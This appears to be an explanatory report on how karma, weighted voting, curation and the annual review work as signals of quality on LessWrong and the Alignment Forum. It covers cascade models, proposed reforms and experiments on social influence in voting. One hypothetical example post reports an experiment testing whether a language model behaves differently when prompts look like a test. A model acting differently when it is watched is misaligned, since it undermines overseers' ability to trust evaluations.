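# Karma, curation, comments and the annual review as signals of quality on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

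## How posts are voted on, promoted and reviewed

LessWrong is a public website for essays and discussion about reasoning and decision-making. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller site, run by the same team, for research on AI alignment, the field that studies how to keep very capable AI systems in line with human values. Researchers in the field publish much of their work on one or both sites. Posts don't need a referee's approval before they appear. Readers judge them afterwards by voting and commenting, and a year or more later some readers take part in an annual review of older posts. Moderators also choose a few recent posts for special promotion.

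An alignment post can therefore carry several marks of approval at once. A newcomer who finds a post with a score of 200 and a star beside the title can see that people liked it, but will find it much harder to see why. The argument may be correct, or readers may have found the post useful, enjoyed the writing, cared about the topic or recognised the author's name. The question of this report is how far a high score reflects each of these, and answering it requires knowing something about how posts are scored.

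This arrangement is generally called post-publication review, in which people criticise and assess a work after it is public, either instead of refereeing before publication or in addition to it. At a machine-learning conference, the organisers assign each submission to a few referees, who report on it before the conference accepts or rejects it. On LessWrong, the work is already public, nobody has a duty to read it, and people choose for themselves what to assess and how closely.

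In the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, the administrators of the two sites use the phrase "peer review" for the rating of posts by many readers. They grant that journals and conferences may once have been the best way to get researchers talking to one another, but argue that a well-designed forum now does better, because publication is immediate and anyone can link to a post. The organisers of a planned journal for the field worry instead, in *An Alignment Journal*, that reviewing uses up scarce researcher time, that individual reviewers get little in return, and that some kinds of alignment work have no suitable pool of reviewers. A forum removes the delay in publishing but does not obviously fix the shortage of careful readers.

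### Two sites on one database

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety research organisation), started LessWrong in 2009. His essays attracted readers who cared about both rationality and AI, so a site about clear thinking came to host much technical work on alignment. LessWrong is a nonprofit funded by donations, and its users may write about almost anything.

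The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, and by the summer of 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. It shares its code, user accounts and database with LessWrong. Alignment Forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if somebody promotes it.

Members do most of the filtering on the AI Alignment Forum, which had between 50 and 100 of them in 2021. A member can post and comment without review, and can promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. The administrators compare members to curators because they can promote others' work, and they set a high standard for membership. A job in alignment research is not enough, even for someone who does it very well. People are usually offered membership only after several existing members have become enthusiastic about their work.

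Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post to the Alignment Forum. Since August 2021 they can also submit directly to the Alignment Forum, where the administrators promise a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. The submission appears on LessWrong in the meantime, and the administrators may use the reaction there to help them decide. Posts are therefore screened, but for whether they fit the forum, and nobody writes a referee's report. By a moderator's own account, there was also a period when no one was paying attention to promotions or new members. A post's absence from the Alignment Forum is therefore weak evidence against it.

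On LessWrong, the karma of a post or comment is the sum of its weighted votes, and a user's karma is the running total they have earned from such votes. Alignment Forum karma is a separate score that counts only votes by that forum's members. A member's vote on an Alignment Forum post changes both scores. LessWrong displays the two side by side, marking Alignment Forum karma with the Greek letter omega. The Alignment Forum displays only the members' score, so the same post can have a score of 150 on one site and 60 on the other.

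### What a vote is worth

A user can cast a normal vote, up or down, with one click, or a strong vote, which counts for more, by holding the button down or tapping twice on a phone. The number of points either kind of vote adds or removes is called the user's vote strength, and it rises with the user's own karma. The LessWrong team says it wants people who have earned the community's trust to have more influence than new arrivals.

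The scale below is the one that jimrandomh and other contributors wrote up on LessWrong.

| Voter's karma (at least) | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
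| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Accounts of the scale differ, mostly because it has changed. In the developers' 2018 trial version, normal votes were worth 1 to 3 points and strong votes 1 to 15. A reader later noticed that the LessWrong FAQ linked to old code with a maximum of 3 for a normal vote, although the limit had been 2 since February 2020. For strong votes, a member of the team recalled from memory a maximum of about 10 points, and thought that two or three users had reached it. That figure fits the table if it describes voters at the time, because a 10-point vote requires 25,000 karma and very few people could reach the totals needed for stronger votes. The table appeared in the same form on the site in April 2025, and with the same numbers in the copy of LessWrong that the alternative reader GreaterWrong served in November 2025.

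Over most of the range, a user's karma must roughly double for their strong vote to gain one point. A newcomer's strong vote is worth no more than a normal one. At 1,000 karma a strong vote is worth three normal votes by the same person, and at 25,000 it is worth five. No rule limits how often a user can cast strong votes. Instead, the developers relied on good faith and the small nuisance of holding the button down. Users still list casting a strong vote every time as a breach of etiquette on the talk page attached to the table.

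LessWrong introduced strong votes in June 2018. At first, every comment began with a strong upvote from its own author, so the score of a comment with few other votes reflected little more than the author's standing. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), the developers therefore announced that comments would start with a normal upvote from their authors, while posts would still start with a strong one.

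Four years later, in June 2022, LessWrong added agreement votes to all new comment threads, after trying them on a number of individual threads. An agreement vote records agreement or disagreement with a comment separately from karma. By 25 June, david_reinstein (2022) was proposing in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* that the EA Forum copy the system. Agreement votes don't affect anyone's karma, and they let a reader upvote a well-argued comment while recording that its conclusion seems false. Posts have no agreement vote, so a reader who admires a post but thinks it mistaken has to combine both opinions in a single karma vote or write a comment.

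### From publication to the front page

In a hypothetical case, a researcher with 600 karma who is not a member of the Alignment Forum publishes a post on LessWrong in March 2025. The post describes an experiment she ran to see whether a language model behaves differently when its prompts look like a test.

Moderators make the first decision about a post. They check new users' first contributions before publication and may reject them. An established author's post is public at once, and the moderators then sort it. If it is not spam, it becomes either a Frontpage post, provided that the author allows this, or a Personal blogpost. Under LessWrong's published criteria, a Frontpage post is broadly relevant to the site's main interests, is not about recent events, and tries to explain instead of persuade. Personal blogposts can be about anything, including site politics and divisive subjects,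 but readers do not see them in the main list unless they change a setting. The moderators sort posts by subject and tone, and nobody at this stage checks whether any experiment a post reports was sound. Their choice still has a large effect on how many people see the post and can vote on it.

Her post starts at 5 points, from her own automatic strong upvote. An author with 10,000 karma would have started at 9.

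Suppose that ten readers then vote on the post. Six have less than 1,000 karma and cast normal upvotes worth 1 point each. Three have more than 1,000 karma and cast normal upvotes worth 2 each. The last has 5,000 karma and casts a strong upvote worth 8. With the 5 points from the author's own vote, the score is now 25 from eleven votes. A single strong downvote from someone with 10,000 karma would reduce it to 16. Readers can see the number of votes by holding the cursor over the score, which is useful because 25 points can come from three people or from twenty-five.

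What happens next depends on time as well as on votes. The LessWrong team describes its ranking of recent posts as a balance between recency and quality, with karma as the measure of quality, and says that it uses the formula of Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. The usual statement of that formula is

score = (p − 1) / (t + 2)^G

where p is the number of points, t is the age of the post in hours, and G is a constant that sets how fast posts sink. If the points stop growing, the score can only fall. The effect of age is steep. A post that is 22 hours old has a denominator 2^G times as large as one that is 10 hours old, so with G above 1, as on Hacker News, it needs more than twice the points to hold the same place. The team first published this account in 2019 and has updated the FAQ only in parts, so the constants in use today, or the ranking itself, may differ.

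Upvotes on the first day keep a post high on the page, where more people see it and can vote on it. A good post that gets little notice in its first hours can drop out of view before the people best able to judge it have seen it. A low score may therefore mean that readers disliked the post, or that hardly anyone read it.

The home page has a separate feed that sorts recent discussion by time rather than karma, so one new comment can bring an old post back into view. On the researcher's post, a commenter might ask whether the test prompts were just longer than the ordinary ones. Other readers can upvote the comment if they think the question is a good one, and use the agreement vote to show whether they think length explains the result. Authors with enough karma can delete comments on their own posts.

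If a member of the Alignment Forum thinks the post belongs there, the member promotes it, which gives the post its second score. Promotion does not make the researcher a member, but she can reply to comments on her post on the Alignment Forum.

### Curation

Curation is the moderators' selection of a few recent posts for special promotion. The choice is editorial, and no vote or karma threshold triggers it. The moderators, who are the core LessWrong team and a few others, choose three posts a week on average. Under LessWrong's published criteria, they look for posts that seem to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". They choose only among Frontpage posts, and almost never take announcements by organisations or news that will not matter in a few years.

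A curated post gets a star beside its title and appears in a home page section with the three latest selections. It is also emailed to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, over half of them opened the email. That is a very large audience for a technical post on alignment, and some of those readers will vote. Curation is therefore partly responsible for the karma a post gains afterward, so karma and curation are not independent signals of quality.

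The curation criteria do not include correctness. A moderator who calls a post insightful presumably thinks it is not badly wrong, but the criteria do not require anyone to rerun the code or look for flaws in the prompts. A post can have two of the four qualities, good writing and instructiveness, even if its main claim is false. The star is good evidence that a few experienced readers thought a post worth other people's time. As of September 2026, the FAQ lists no changes made that year to the rules for voting, the front page or curation.

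### The annual review

The slowest judgement of a post comes from the annual review, in which LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least about a year old. According to the team's description on LessWrong, essentially unchanged as of October 2026, the review is meant to find out whether posts still seem valuable once the initial excitement has faded and their flaws have had time to surface. It runs in winter and has three phases. For about two weeks, users cast preliminary votes on posts from the year under review, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. Over the next four weeks, users discuss the nominated posts and write reviews, which are comments assessing a post. A post with no written review goes no further. The final vote takes another two weeks. Review votes are counted separately from karma. The team kept this procedure for the review of 2024's posts,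 which it announced in December 2025 in *Are we full of bullshit?*.

On the same timetable, the researcher's post of March 2025 comes up for nomination in December 2026. By then other people may have repeated her experiment with newer models, cited it or forgotten it. If two voters nominate the post and one person reviews it, it reaches the final vote. The moderators rely heavily on the result when choosing posts for "Best of LessWrong", the site's permanent display of each year's top posts, but leave some room for editorial judgement. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023, and the display for that year has room for 50.

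## What a vote is meant to say and how weighted votes add up

LessWrong's software sets how many points a vote is worth, but each voter decides what the vote means. The site's FAQ encourages people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Some users instead upvote conclusions they agree with. Others decide what total score a post deserves and vote to move its current score closer to that total.

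Rafael Harth asked about this last habit in *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, after strongly downvoting a post that he would have upvoted at a lower score. Some who replied did the same and defended it, while others thought it ruined the system. The disagreement matters to anyone reading a score, because the same opinions add up to different totals under different voting rules. None of these rules makes a vote a direct judgment of whether a post is correct. For example, a reader who wants more posts on a neglected problem may upvote one that they think gets it wrong.

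### What each rule leaves out

If everyone upvotes to mean "more of this", the score counts how many people liked a post, which depends heavily on how many saw it. A post that ten people read and all upvote gets 10 points, while one that a hundred people read and thirty upvote gets 30. One commenter on Harth's question put this as karma = appeal × visibility. Voting this way also loses most of the information about how strongly people feel, because a reader who finds a post mildly useful and one who finds it superb may both click once. Strong votes restore some of that information.

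When people vote based on whether they agree, the score measures how popular the conclusion is among voters. A careful argument for an unpopular view can then score lower than a careless argument for a popular one. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, but posts don't.

Target voting, in which people vote to move the score towards the total they think is fair, is meant to recover strength of opinion. A commenter called jimmy argued that if everybody votes this way, the score ends up at the median of those totals. This is only roughly right, since each person can move the score by no more than their own vote. Suppose 101 readers with one-point votes want totals spread evenly from 0 to 100. The median is 50, but at a score of 50 about as many readers would vote down as up, and their votes would add up to about zero. The score instead settles near 33, with about 67 upvotes and 34 downvotes.

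The table compares the two rules for four imaginary posts. All votes are worth one point, and the author's own vote is left out.

| Readers' opinions | "More of this" | Target total |
|---|---|---|
| Forty like it mildly and think it deserves 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Twenty think it deserves 100, twenty are indifferent | 20 | 20 if the indifferent abstain, 0 if they vote towards 0 |
| Twenty like it, twenty dislike it | 0 | 0 |
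| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 |

When readers vote by "more of this", the post that nobody loves scores higher than the post that half its readers love. Target voting can correct this, but only if indifferent readers don't vote. Harth said he usually abstains when he is indifferent, because other people may have got more from a post than he did.

The last two rows have the same score under either rule. A post whose readers are evenly divided scores the same as a post that nobody opened. The number of votes distinguishes the two, since one has forty and the other has none, but it doesn't show how many were upvotes and how many were downvotes, and LessWrong deliberately doesn't publish those counts separately. Because votes are weighted, a reader can't work out the split from the score and the number of votes either. A score of 12 from four votes could be four strong upvotes worth 3 each, or upvotes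 worth 9, 2 and 2 and a downvote worth 1.

Another problem with target voting is that the final score depends on the order in which people vote, even if their opinions stay the same. A commenter on *Karma votes blind to or accounting for score* illustrated this with a crackpot article containing one interesting idea. Twenty people want to downvote it, twenty think it should stand at exactly zero, and five like it. If the downvoters vote first, the score falls to −20, the second group brings it back to 0, and the five who like it raise it to +5. If those five vote first, the second group cancels their votes and the downvoters then take the score to −20.

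A LessWrong developer, speaking for himself, replied to this kind of worry that people can come back and change their votes. That would work here, because the middle group could then hold the score at 0 whatever order people voted in. But it requires people to keep revisiting old posts, and few will. The EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, runs a version of the same voting system. A commenter there, replying to *How should EA Forum readers vote on comments posts tags*, made the simpler complaint that someone who downvotes a post because its score is too high is cancelling another person's vote.

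In practice readers mix all of these rules. The same developer thought karma was too noisy to have any exact meaning, and was content with that because it mostly gave reasonable results. That is a fair defence of using karma to sort a page, but a much weaker reason to think that a post with 80 points is better than one with 50.

### Eight votes against sixty

Weighting also makes scores harder to interpret, because a post can have a negative score even when most voters upvoted it. On the scale in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a user with 10,000 karma has a normal vote worth 2 points and a strong vote worth 9. If sixty people with less than 1,000 karma each cast a normal upvote on a post, and eight people with 10,000 karma each cast a strong downvote, the upvotes add 60 points and the downvotes remove 72. The score is then −12, although 88% of the voters upvoted.

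If the eight had clicked once instead of holding the button down, they would have removed 16 points, leaving the post at 44. If the sixty each had 100 karma and used strong votes, worth 3 points each, the score would be 108 even with the eight strong downvotes. So the same 68 people, with the same likes and dislikes, can produce a score of −12, 44 or 108.

Differences in voters' influence come more from how freely they use strong votes than from their karma. A strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma counts only one and a half times as much as one from someone with 1,000. A user with 100 karma who always uses strong votes has more effect on each post's score than a user with 10,000 karma who never uses them.

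### Should experienced users count for more?

Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding of LessWrong in 2017, thinks weighted voting has helped the site on average. He argues that on most of the internet, whoever arrives when something becomes popular decides its score. The top posts in many sections of Reddit have little to do with the section's subject, because they reached the site's front page and strangers voted on them. If the sixty upvoters in the example had followed a link from somewhere else, a defender of weighting would say that the system worked as intended when it produced a score of −12.

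The other argument for weighting is that experienced users judge better. How much better would they have to be? Suppose that each voter is right about whether a post is good with probability p, that the voters judge independently, and that good and bad posts are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the best weight for a vote as

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

If newcomers are right 55% of the time, a voter deserves nine times their weight only if that voter is right about 86% of the time. If newcomers are right 60% of the time, the figure is 97%. A 9-to-1 ratio is therefore justified only if the gap in judgement is very large or newcomers are barely better than chance. A 9-to-6 ratio between two established users requires a much smaller gap.

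LessWrong's vote weights also measure a voter's judgement only indirectly. Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2018), argue that voters who supported good choices in the past should have more weight than those who supported bad ones, and look for weighting schemes that do almost as well as the best single voter would have done in hindsight. LessWrong instead gives more weight to people whose posts and comments others upvoted. Someone may write well and vote carelessly, and a reader with excellent judgement who never posts stays at one point per vote.

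Czynski argued against weighted voting in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* ("weighted voting must be destroyed", 2021). The main objection concerns social proof, the tendency to believe something because others seem to. Everyone sees the scores and knows that everyone else sees them, and Czynski thinks this makes it common knowledge that well-known users are right, even when they aren't. Asked why weighting in particular makes this worse, Czynski answered that it extends respected people's influence from what they write to everything they vote for. The proposed remedies range from sorting posts by unweighted votes to abolishing votes on comments.

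A member of the LessWrong team replied that new writers kept arriving, earning a reputation and changing the site's culture, which is hard to reconcile with a closed circle. Another commenter pointed out that if high-karma users do judge better, the gain in accuracy may outweigh the harm from social proof, and that Czynski had given no evidence about the size of either. Someone else asked for examples of excellent posts by unknown authors that had strangely low scores. That is the right evidence to ask for, though the low scores make such posts hard to find.

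One user, who believed they had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong, accepted in a reply that Czynski had found a big downside. They were embarrassed not to have foreseen it, but weren't sure it outweighed the benefits.

*Revisiting the karma system*, a post about the EA Forum, raises the concern that over time people with popular views earn karma, gain voting power and can then lift posts they like. Defenders of the system had answered that vote strength grows only roughly with the logarithm of karma, so no small group can dominate the voting. The post's author had published fewer than a dozen top-level posts there and already had a strong vote worth 5, nearly 6, which seemed far too much compared with a beginner's. Growing vote strength also inflates scores. On LessWrong's scale, ten readers whose votes once gave a post 10 points give it 20 after they pass 1,000 karma,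 so an old post and a new one with equal scores may not have been equally popular.

Both sides rely on voters' restraint. Some users with powerful votes say they cast strong votes on comments less often than they used to, because a 10-point vote would far outweigh everyone else's. One added that this reluctance would disappear if enough people suspected others of abusing their votes.

### How the first votes can decide the rest

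The formula for weights assumed that voters judge independently. On LessWrong, voters can see the current score before they vote. This can lead to an information cascade, in which later voters follow earlier ones instead of adding their own information, even if everyone behaves sensibly.

Suppose a post is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reader's private impression is right 70% of the time. Readers arrive one by one and see the post's score, which starts at 0. Each vote is worth one point. Readers upvote if the post seems more likely to be good and downvote if it seems more likely to be bad. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own impression.

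1. The first reader has nothing else to go on and votes by their own impression. Say it is favourable, so the score is +1.
2. The second reader can infer that the first one liked the post. If the second reader's impression is unfavourable, the two cancel out, the reader downvotes and the score returns to 0. If it is favourable, the score becomes +2.
3. A third reader who sees +2 knows of two favourable impressions. Even if their own is unfavourable, the odds are still 7 to 3 that the post is good, so they upvote regardless.
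4. The fourth reader learns nothing from the third vote and is in the same position. So is everyone after that.

The same thing happens in reverse at −2. A score of +50 can therefore rest on the opinions of two people.

When a good post has a score of 0, the next two impressions are both favourable with probability 0.49 and both unfavourable with probability 0.09. Otherwise the score returns to 0 and the process repeats. A good post therefore ends in an upward cascade with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The probability is 0.95 for a good post whose first vote is an upvote and 0.59 for one whose first vote is a downvote. After fifty votes, most good posts would be close to +50, but 41% of those whose first vote was a downvote would be close to −50. Fifty people who voted without seeing the score would give a good post about +20 on average, and would leave it below zero only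 about once in a thousand times.

Real readers follow the score less closely than this. In a version of the model with weaker copying, 30% of voters copy the direction of the current score and the rest vote their own opinion. At a score of 0, everyone votes their own opinion. If 60% of readers like a post, it has a 91% chance of ending up permanently positive when the first vote is an upvote, and a 56% chance when it is a downvote. A post that 75% of readers like eventually recovers from any bad start, because slightly more than half of new votes are upvotes even while its score is negative. The model predicts that early votes matter most for posts of middling appeal.

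LessWrong's rules could strengthen the effect. The author's automatic strong vote gives posts by high-karma users a head start, which hurried readers may mistake for approval if they don't subtract it. One early strong vote can also look like the approval of nine people. Target voters counteract the effect by downvoting anything whose karma they think is too high.

### Other ways to score a post

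Several proposals would change how points add up without asking anyone to judge differently. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* suggests abolishing strong votes on the EA Forum or halving their weight. Halving would change the score in the earlier example from −12 to 24. One of Harth's commenters wanted a "mehvote", which would move a score towards zero but never past it. A post with five upvotes and five mehvotes would score somewhere below 5. A LessWrong developer has sketched a score that works more like an average than a sum and stays hidden until the reader has voted. This would correct for audience size and prevent most of the cascade, but readers could no longer use the score to decide what to read.

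Other proposals go after the weights. *Dynamic karma and static karma* would separate a user's reputation as a writer from their weight as a voter, which LessWrong currently derives from one number. Eigenkarma, with which Habryka was experimenting in 2017, applies the idea behind Google's PageRank to people. A user's weight depends on upvotes from users who themselves have weight:

wᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ wⱼ

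Here wᵢ is the weight of user i, and sᵢⱼ is the share of user j's upvotes that go to user i. The definition is circular, but it can be solved with linear algebra. New accounts upvoting one another would gain nothing unless trusted users upvoted them too. However, the system would need some way to give newcomers weight, and a post's points would change whenever its voters' weights changed, even if nobody cast a new vote on it.

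*EigenKarma* (2023) describes a personal version, built by volunteers, that has no global score. Each reader sees the karma given by people they have upvoted, by people whom those people have upvoted, and so on. Votes from anyone outside that network would make no difference, however many there were. Critics replied that readers would end up in bubbles of people they already agree with, and that nobody would know what the community as a whole was paying attention to. The scheme also treats liking someone's writing as trusting their votes, a weakness it shares with the present weights.

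*Improving on the Karma System* (2021) comes closest of the proposals to measuring correctness. Readers would thank an author with one button and rate quality separately on a five-star scale, with up to one star each for clarity, interest, correctness, informativeness and friendliness. Moderators would carefully assess a sample of posts, and voters whose ratings came close to theirs would gain voting weight. Two built-in ratings of 1.75 and 3.75 would keep the first voter from determining the average alone, so a first rating of 5 stars from someone with a weight of 1 would produce an average of 3.5. This system would separate gratitude from quality and reward good judging instead of good writing. It would also make the moderators the standard of quality and, by its own account, leave bandwagons about as likely as before.

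A later proposal for a research platform, posted on LessWrong, would require anyone who scored a post from 1 to 10 to explain the score in writing, and other users would rate the explanation. Readers could then see why a post scored 4, but far fewer people would bother to vote.

### What data could settle

Data can't settle what a vote ought to mean, and a survey could only show how many people follow each rule. Several of the other claims can be tested. Score inflation would show up as a rise in points per vote over the years. To test whether high-karma users judge better, someone could compare their votes with a later verdict on the same posts, such as the annual review, and check whether weighted scores predict that verdict better than unweighted vote counts do. The later verdict would need to come from somewhat different people for the test to be very useful. The site's own team would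 have to do most of this work, because readers can't see who cast which vote.

Cascades are harder to detect in ordinary voting records, because a post with good early votes may just be a good post. A test would have to assign the first vote at random and track the votes that follow. If readers imitate one another, a larger share of them should upvote the posts that were given an upvote first. That share should stay the same, while the total grows, if a high score only brings in more readers.

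## Experiments on whether scores and comments sway voters

Researchers have run several experiments that gave early praise to items chosen at random. The only one with published results from LessWrong seems to have covered 17 posts. Much larger experiments on other websites had people judging news comments, programming questions and pictures.

### Seventeen coin flips on LessWrong

In February 2012, the LessWrong user Grognor remarked in a chat channel that the first comment on a surprising number of the site's top-scoring articles began with "upvoted". Grognor thought such comments made later readers more likely to upvote. Another user objected that an excellent post would attract both the comment and the votes. *LW anchoring experiment*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, describes how he tried to find out who was right. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or opinion on later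 judgements.

Gwern registered a second account and gave it a normal-looking history. Each time he published a post, he flipped a coin. On heads, the second account commented "Upvoted" with a stock reason, such as "thorough citation of claims" or "not at all obvious". On tails, it commented "Downvoted" with a reason such as "too heavy on math" or "not very interesting". He recorded the post's karma 30 days later. To get more posts, he invited eight other frequent authors to do the same and shared the account's password with those who agreed. He had planned to continue for a year but lost interest by September.

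The decoy account never voted on the posts, so the experiment tested the effect of a comment alone. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* that the account did vote, but Gwern's description rules this out.

| Decoy comment | Karma after 30 days | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" (8 posts) | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44.0 | 35.5 |
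| "Downvoted" (9 posts) | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 20.8 | 19 |

Almost half of the 23-point gap comes from a single post, the one that reached 120, which was by Yvain, one of the site's most popular writers. Without it, the "Upvoted" mean falls to 33 and the gap to 12. The "Upvoted" median falls to 22, only 3 points above the other group's median.

Because of this outlier, Gwern used a Mann-Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the scores. Of the 72 possible pairs of one "Upvoted" and one "Downvoted" post, the "Upvoted" post has the higher score in 53, counting each tie as half. With no effect, the expected count would be 36, and chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). Without Yvain's post, the count is 44 out of 63 (p = 0.20).

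Gwern also fitted a Poisson model, which gave a far lower p-value, about two in a million even without the outlier, but this greatly overstates the evidence. The model assumes that karma points arrive independently at a fixed rate, so posts with the same kind of comment should differ only by chance. If their average score is 21, the standard deviation should be about 4.6. In the "Downvoted" group it was 11.7, because posts differ in quality, topic and audience. In the other group it was 36, while the model predicts less than 7. A standard correction for this extra spread raises the p-value to about 0.06 with Yvain's post and 0.13 without it, close to the rank test's result.

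Gwern still counted the results as evidence for an effect. He argued that with so few posts, only an implausibly large effect could have reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The small sample could have caused the test to miss a real effect, but that doesn't make the evidence for one any stronger. If scores vary as much as they did here without the outlier, an experiment needs about 26 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, and more than 150 in each for a gap of 5 points.

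The experiment also had no group of posts without a decoy comment, so even a clear gap would not have shown whether praise raised scores or criticism lowered them. The authors who took part knew which comment their post had received and could have replied to it or written differently in the thread.

Gwern estimated that the "Downvoted" comments themselves scored about −6.4 on average and the "Upvoted" ones about −0.3, although the reasons in both were equally thin. He concluded that LessWrong was hostile to poorly thought-out criticism but tolerated empty praise. His 95% interval for the difference ran from about 2 to 10 points, so this result is much clearer than the main one. LessWrong hid comments with low enough scores, so some voters may never have seen the criticism, which complicates the main test.

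Gwern's experiment is the most relevant in one respect, since it used real LessWrong posts and voters. But it took place six years before the site introduced strong votes, and a stranger's one-line comment is a much weaker signal than a displayed score of 80.

### Random first votes on a news site

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that manipulated votes on a Reddit-like news site that the researchers couldn't name. They gave some comments an artificial first upvote, gave others an artificial first downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

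The fake upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Both are relative increases. For example, if 5 in 100 readers would upvote a comment without the fake upvote, between 6 and 7 would upvote it with one.

The fake downvote had no lasting effect on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some people piled on while others corrected the low score, and that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Herding on that site therefore inflated scores but rarely lowered them permanently. The simple cascade model, in which a bad start lowers scores as much as a good start raises them, is wrong about bad starts here.

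An upvote could raise a comment's score by persuading readers to think better of it, or just by drawing in more of the people who would have liked it anyway. To separate these effects, Taylor and his co-authors followed the same users over time. The artificial votes increased turnout, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. Upvotes made up a larger share of the votes cast by the same groups of users, so changed opinions were at least part of the explanation.

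It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a long technical post. A reader can judge a news comment in a few seconds, and the judgement has little consequence. Someone who spends half an hour on an argument about how neural networks generalise may form a firmer opinion of their own. But a reader who can't follow the mathematics has more reason to rely on the score than a reader of news comments does. The fake vote was also worth only one point, while one early strong vote on LessWrong can be worth 9. Nor does the experiment show that the 25% increase applies to high scores, so that one early upvote would turn a score of 160 into 200.

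The news site also differed from LessWrong in not making highly rated comments more visible, as Turner points out. An early upvote may therefore have a larger effect on LessWrong.

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants voted on ganimals, computer-generated mixtures of animals. The researchers divided participants into separate "worlds" whose votes didn't mix, so that the same contest could play out several times. They also randomised whether participants could see how popular each ganimal was. The paper reports that visible votes led different worlds to develop different favourites. A forum can't easily repeat this with its posts, since each post has only one history.

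### When a vote brings more readers

*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where votes do affect visibility. Between June and October 2022, the researchers gave randomly chosen new questions one or two anonymous upvotes within hours of posting. They analysed 22,856 questions, each by a different user.

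After four weeks, the upvoted questions had about 12 more views than the comparison questions, which averaged 75. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to have received a new answer, compared with a base rate of 56%. Their scores were only about 0.2 points higher, which is either a small gain on top of the artificial votes or, if the figure includes those votes, a sign that other voters cancelled most of them. The second artificial upvote made almost no further difference, so there is no sign that upvotes kept attracting more upvotes.

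For a forum, the extra replies may matter more than the extra points. A LessWrong post that gets a lucky early upvote should reach more readers, including some who can find its mistakes, so the upvote can bring more scrutiny as well as more approval.

Receiving one upvote also made people 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer somebody else's. If the same happens on LessWrong, early votes affect which writers stay as well as how their posts score. These results are less certain than the sample size suggests, because the researchers lost about a third of the intended sample, mostly through deleted questions. Under the worst assumptions about the missing questions, the combined effects of one or two upvotes on asking and on answering could each be zero. The effects of a single upvote remain above zero under the same assumptions.

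Existing votes can also give a rougher estimate without an experiment. The model in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) estimates how likely an answer would be to get a positive vote if it appeared elsewhere on the page, or if its earlier votes had been evenly split. This separates the effect of position from the effect of copying earlier votes only if the model has estimated the answer's quality correctly, an assumption that experiments with random votes don't require.

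### Comparing scores with independent opinions

Even if early votes distort some scores, the final ranking might still be roughly what people would have chosen on their own. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an online game. Players saw two pictures posted to the same section of Reddit, with their titles but without their scores. They chose the one they preferred and guessed which had done better on Reddit. The guessing was mainly there to make the game fun. In total, 2,660 players made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

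Most people preferred the picture with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs (±4.6 percentage points), compared with the 50% expected by chance. When one picture was in the top 5% of its section and the other was in the bottom half, the figure rose to nearly 90%. Among pictures in the top quarter, differences in score were almost no help in predicting which one people preferred.

Glenski and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to social influence and ranking on Reddit. Some must also come from chance, because many pairs were close. Individual players preferred the higher-scoring picture only 54% of the time. If 54% of all possible players prefer one picture, a majority of a random sample of 51 will prefer it only about 72% of the time. So even if the more popular picture had always scored higher on Reddit, the scores would often have failed to match the game's result. The 68% figure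 therefore probably somewhat understates the scores' reliability.

Glenski and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. In eight copies of an artificial music market, listeners could see what others had downloaded, and in a ninth they chose independently. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely ended up at the bottom of the other eight markets, and the songs they liked least rarely stayed at the top. The final order of the remaining songs was unpredictable.

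Experience didn't help people guess Reddit scores. Players who were active in a section guessed right 62.8% of the time, compared with 63.5% for players who didn't use it. This is weak evidence on whether experienced LessWrong users deserve extra voting power, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures that required no specialist knowledge. LessWrong users need such knowledge to judge, for example, whether an experiment on a language model had a proper control.

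Reddit scores matched the players' preferences better in small sections than in large ones. That may be encouraging for a site as small as LessWrong, but the comparison covers only eight sections. The nearly 90% figure also comes from relatively few pairs. Many of the players came from a section about web games, and they judged the pictures months or years after Reddit users had voted on them.

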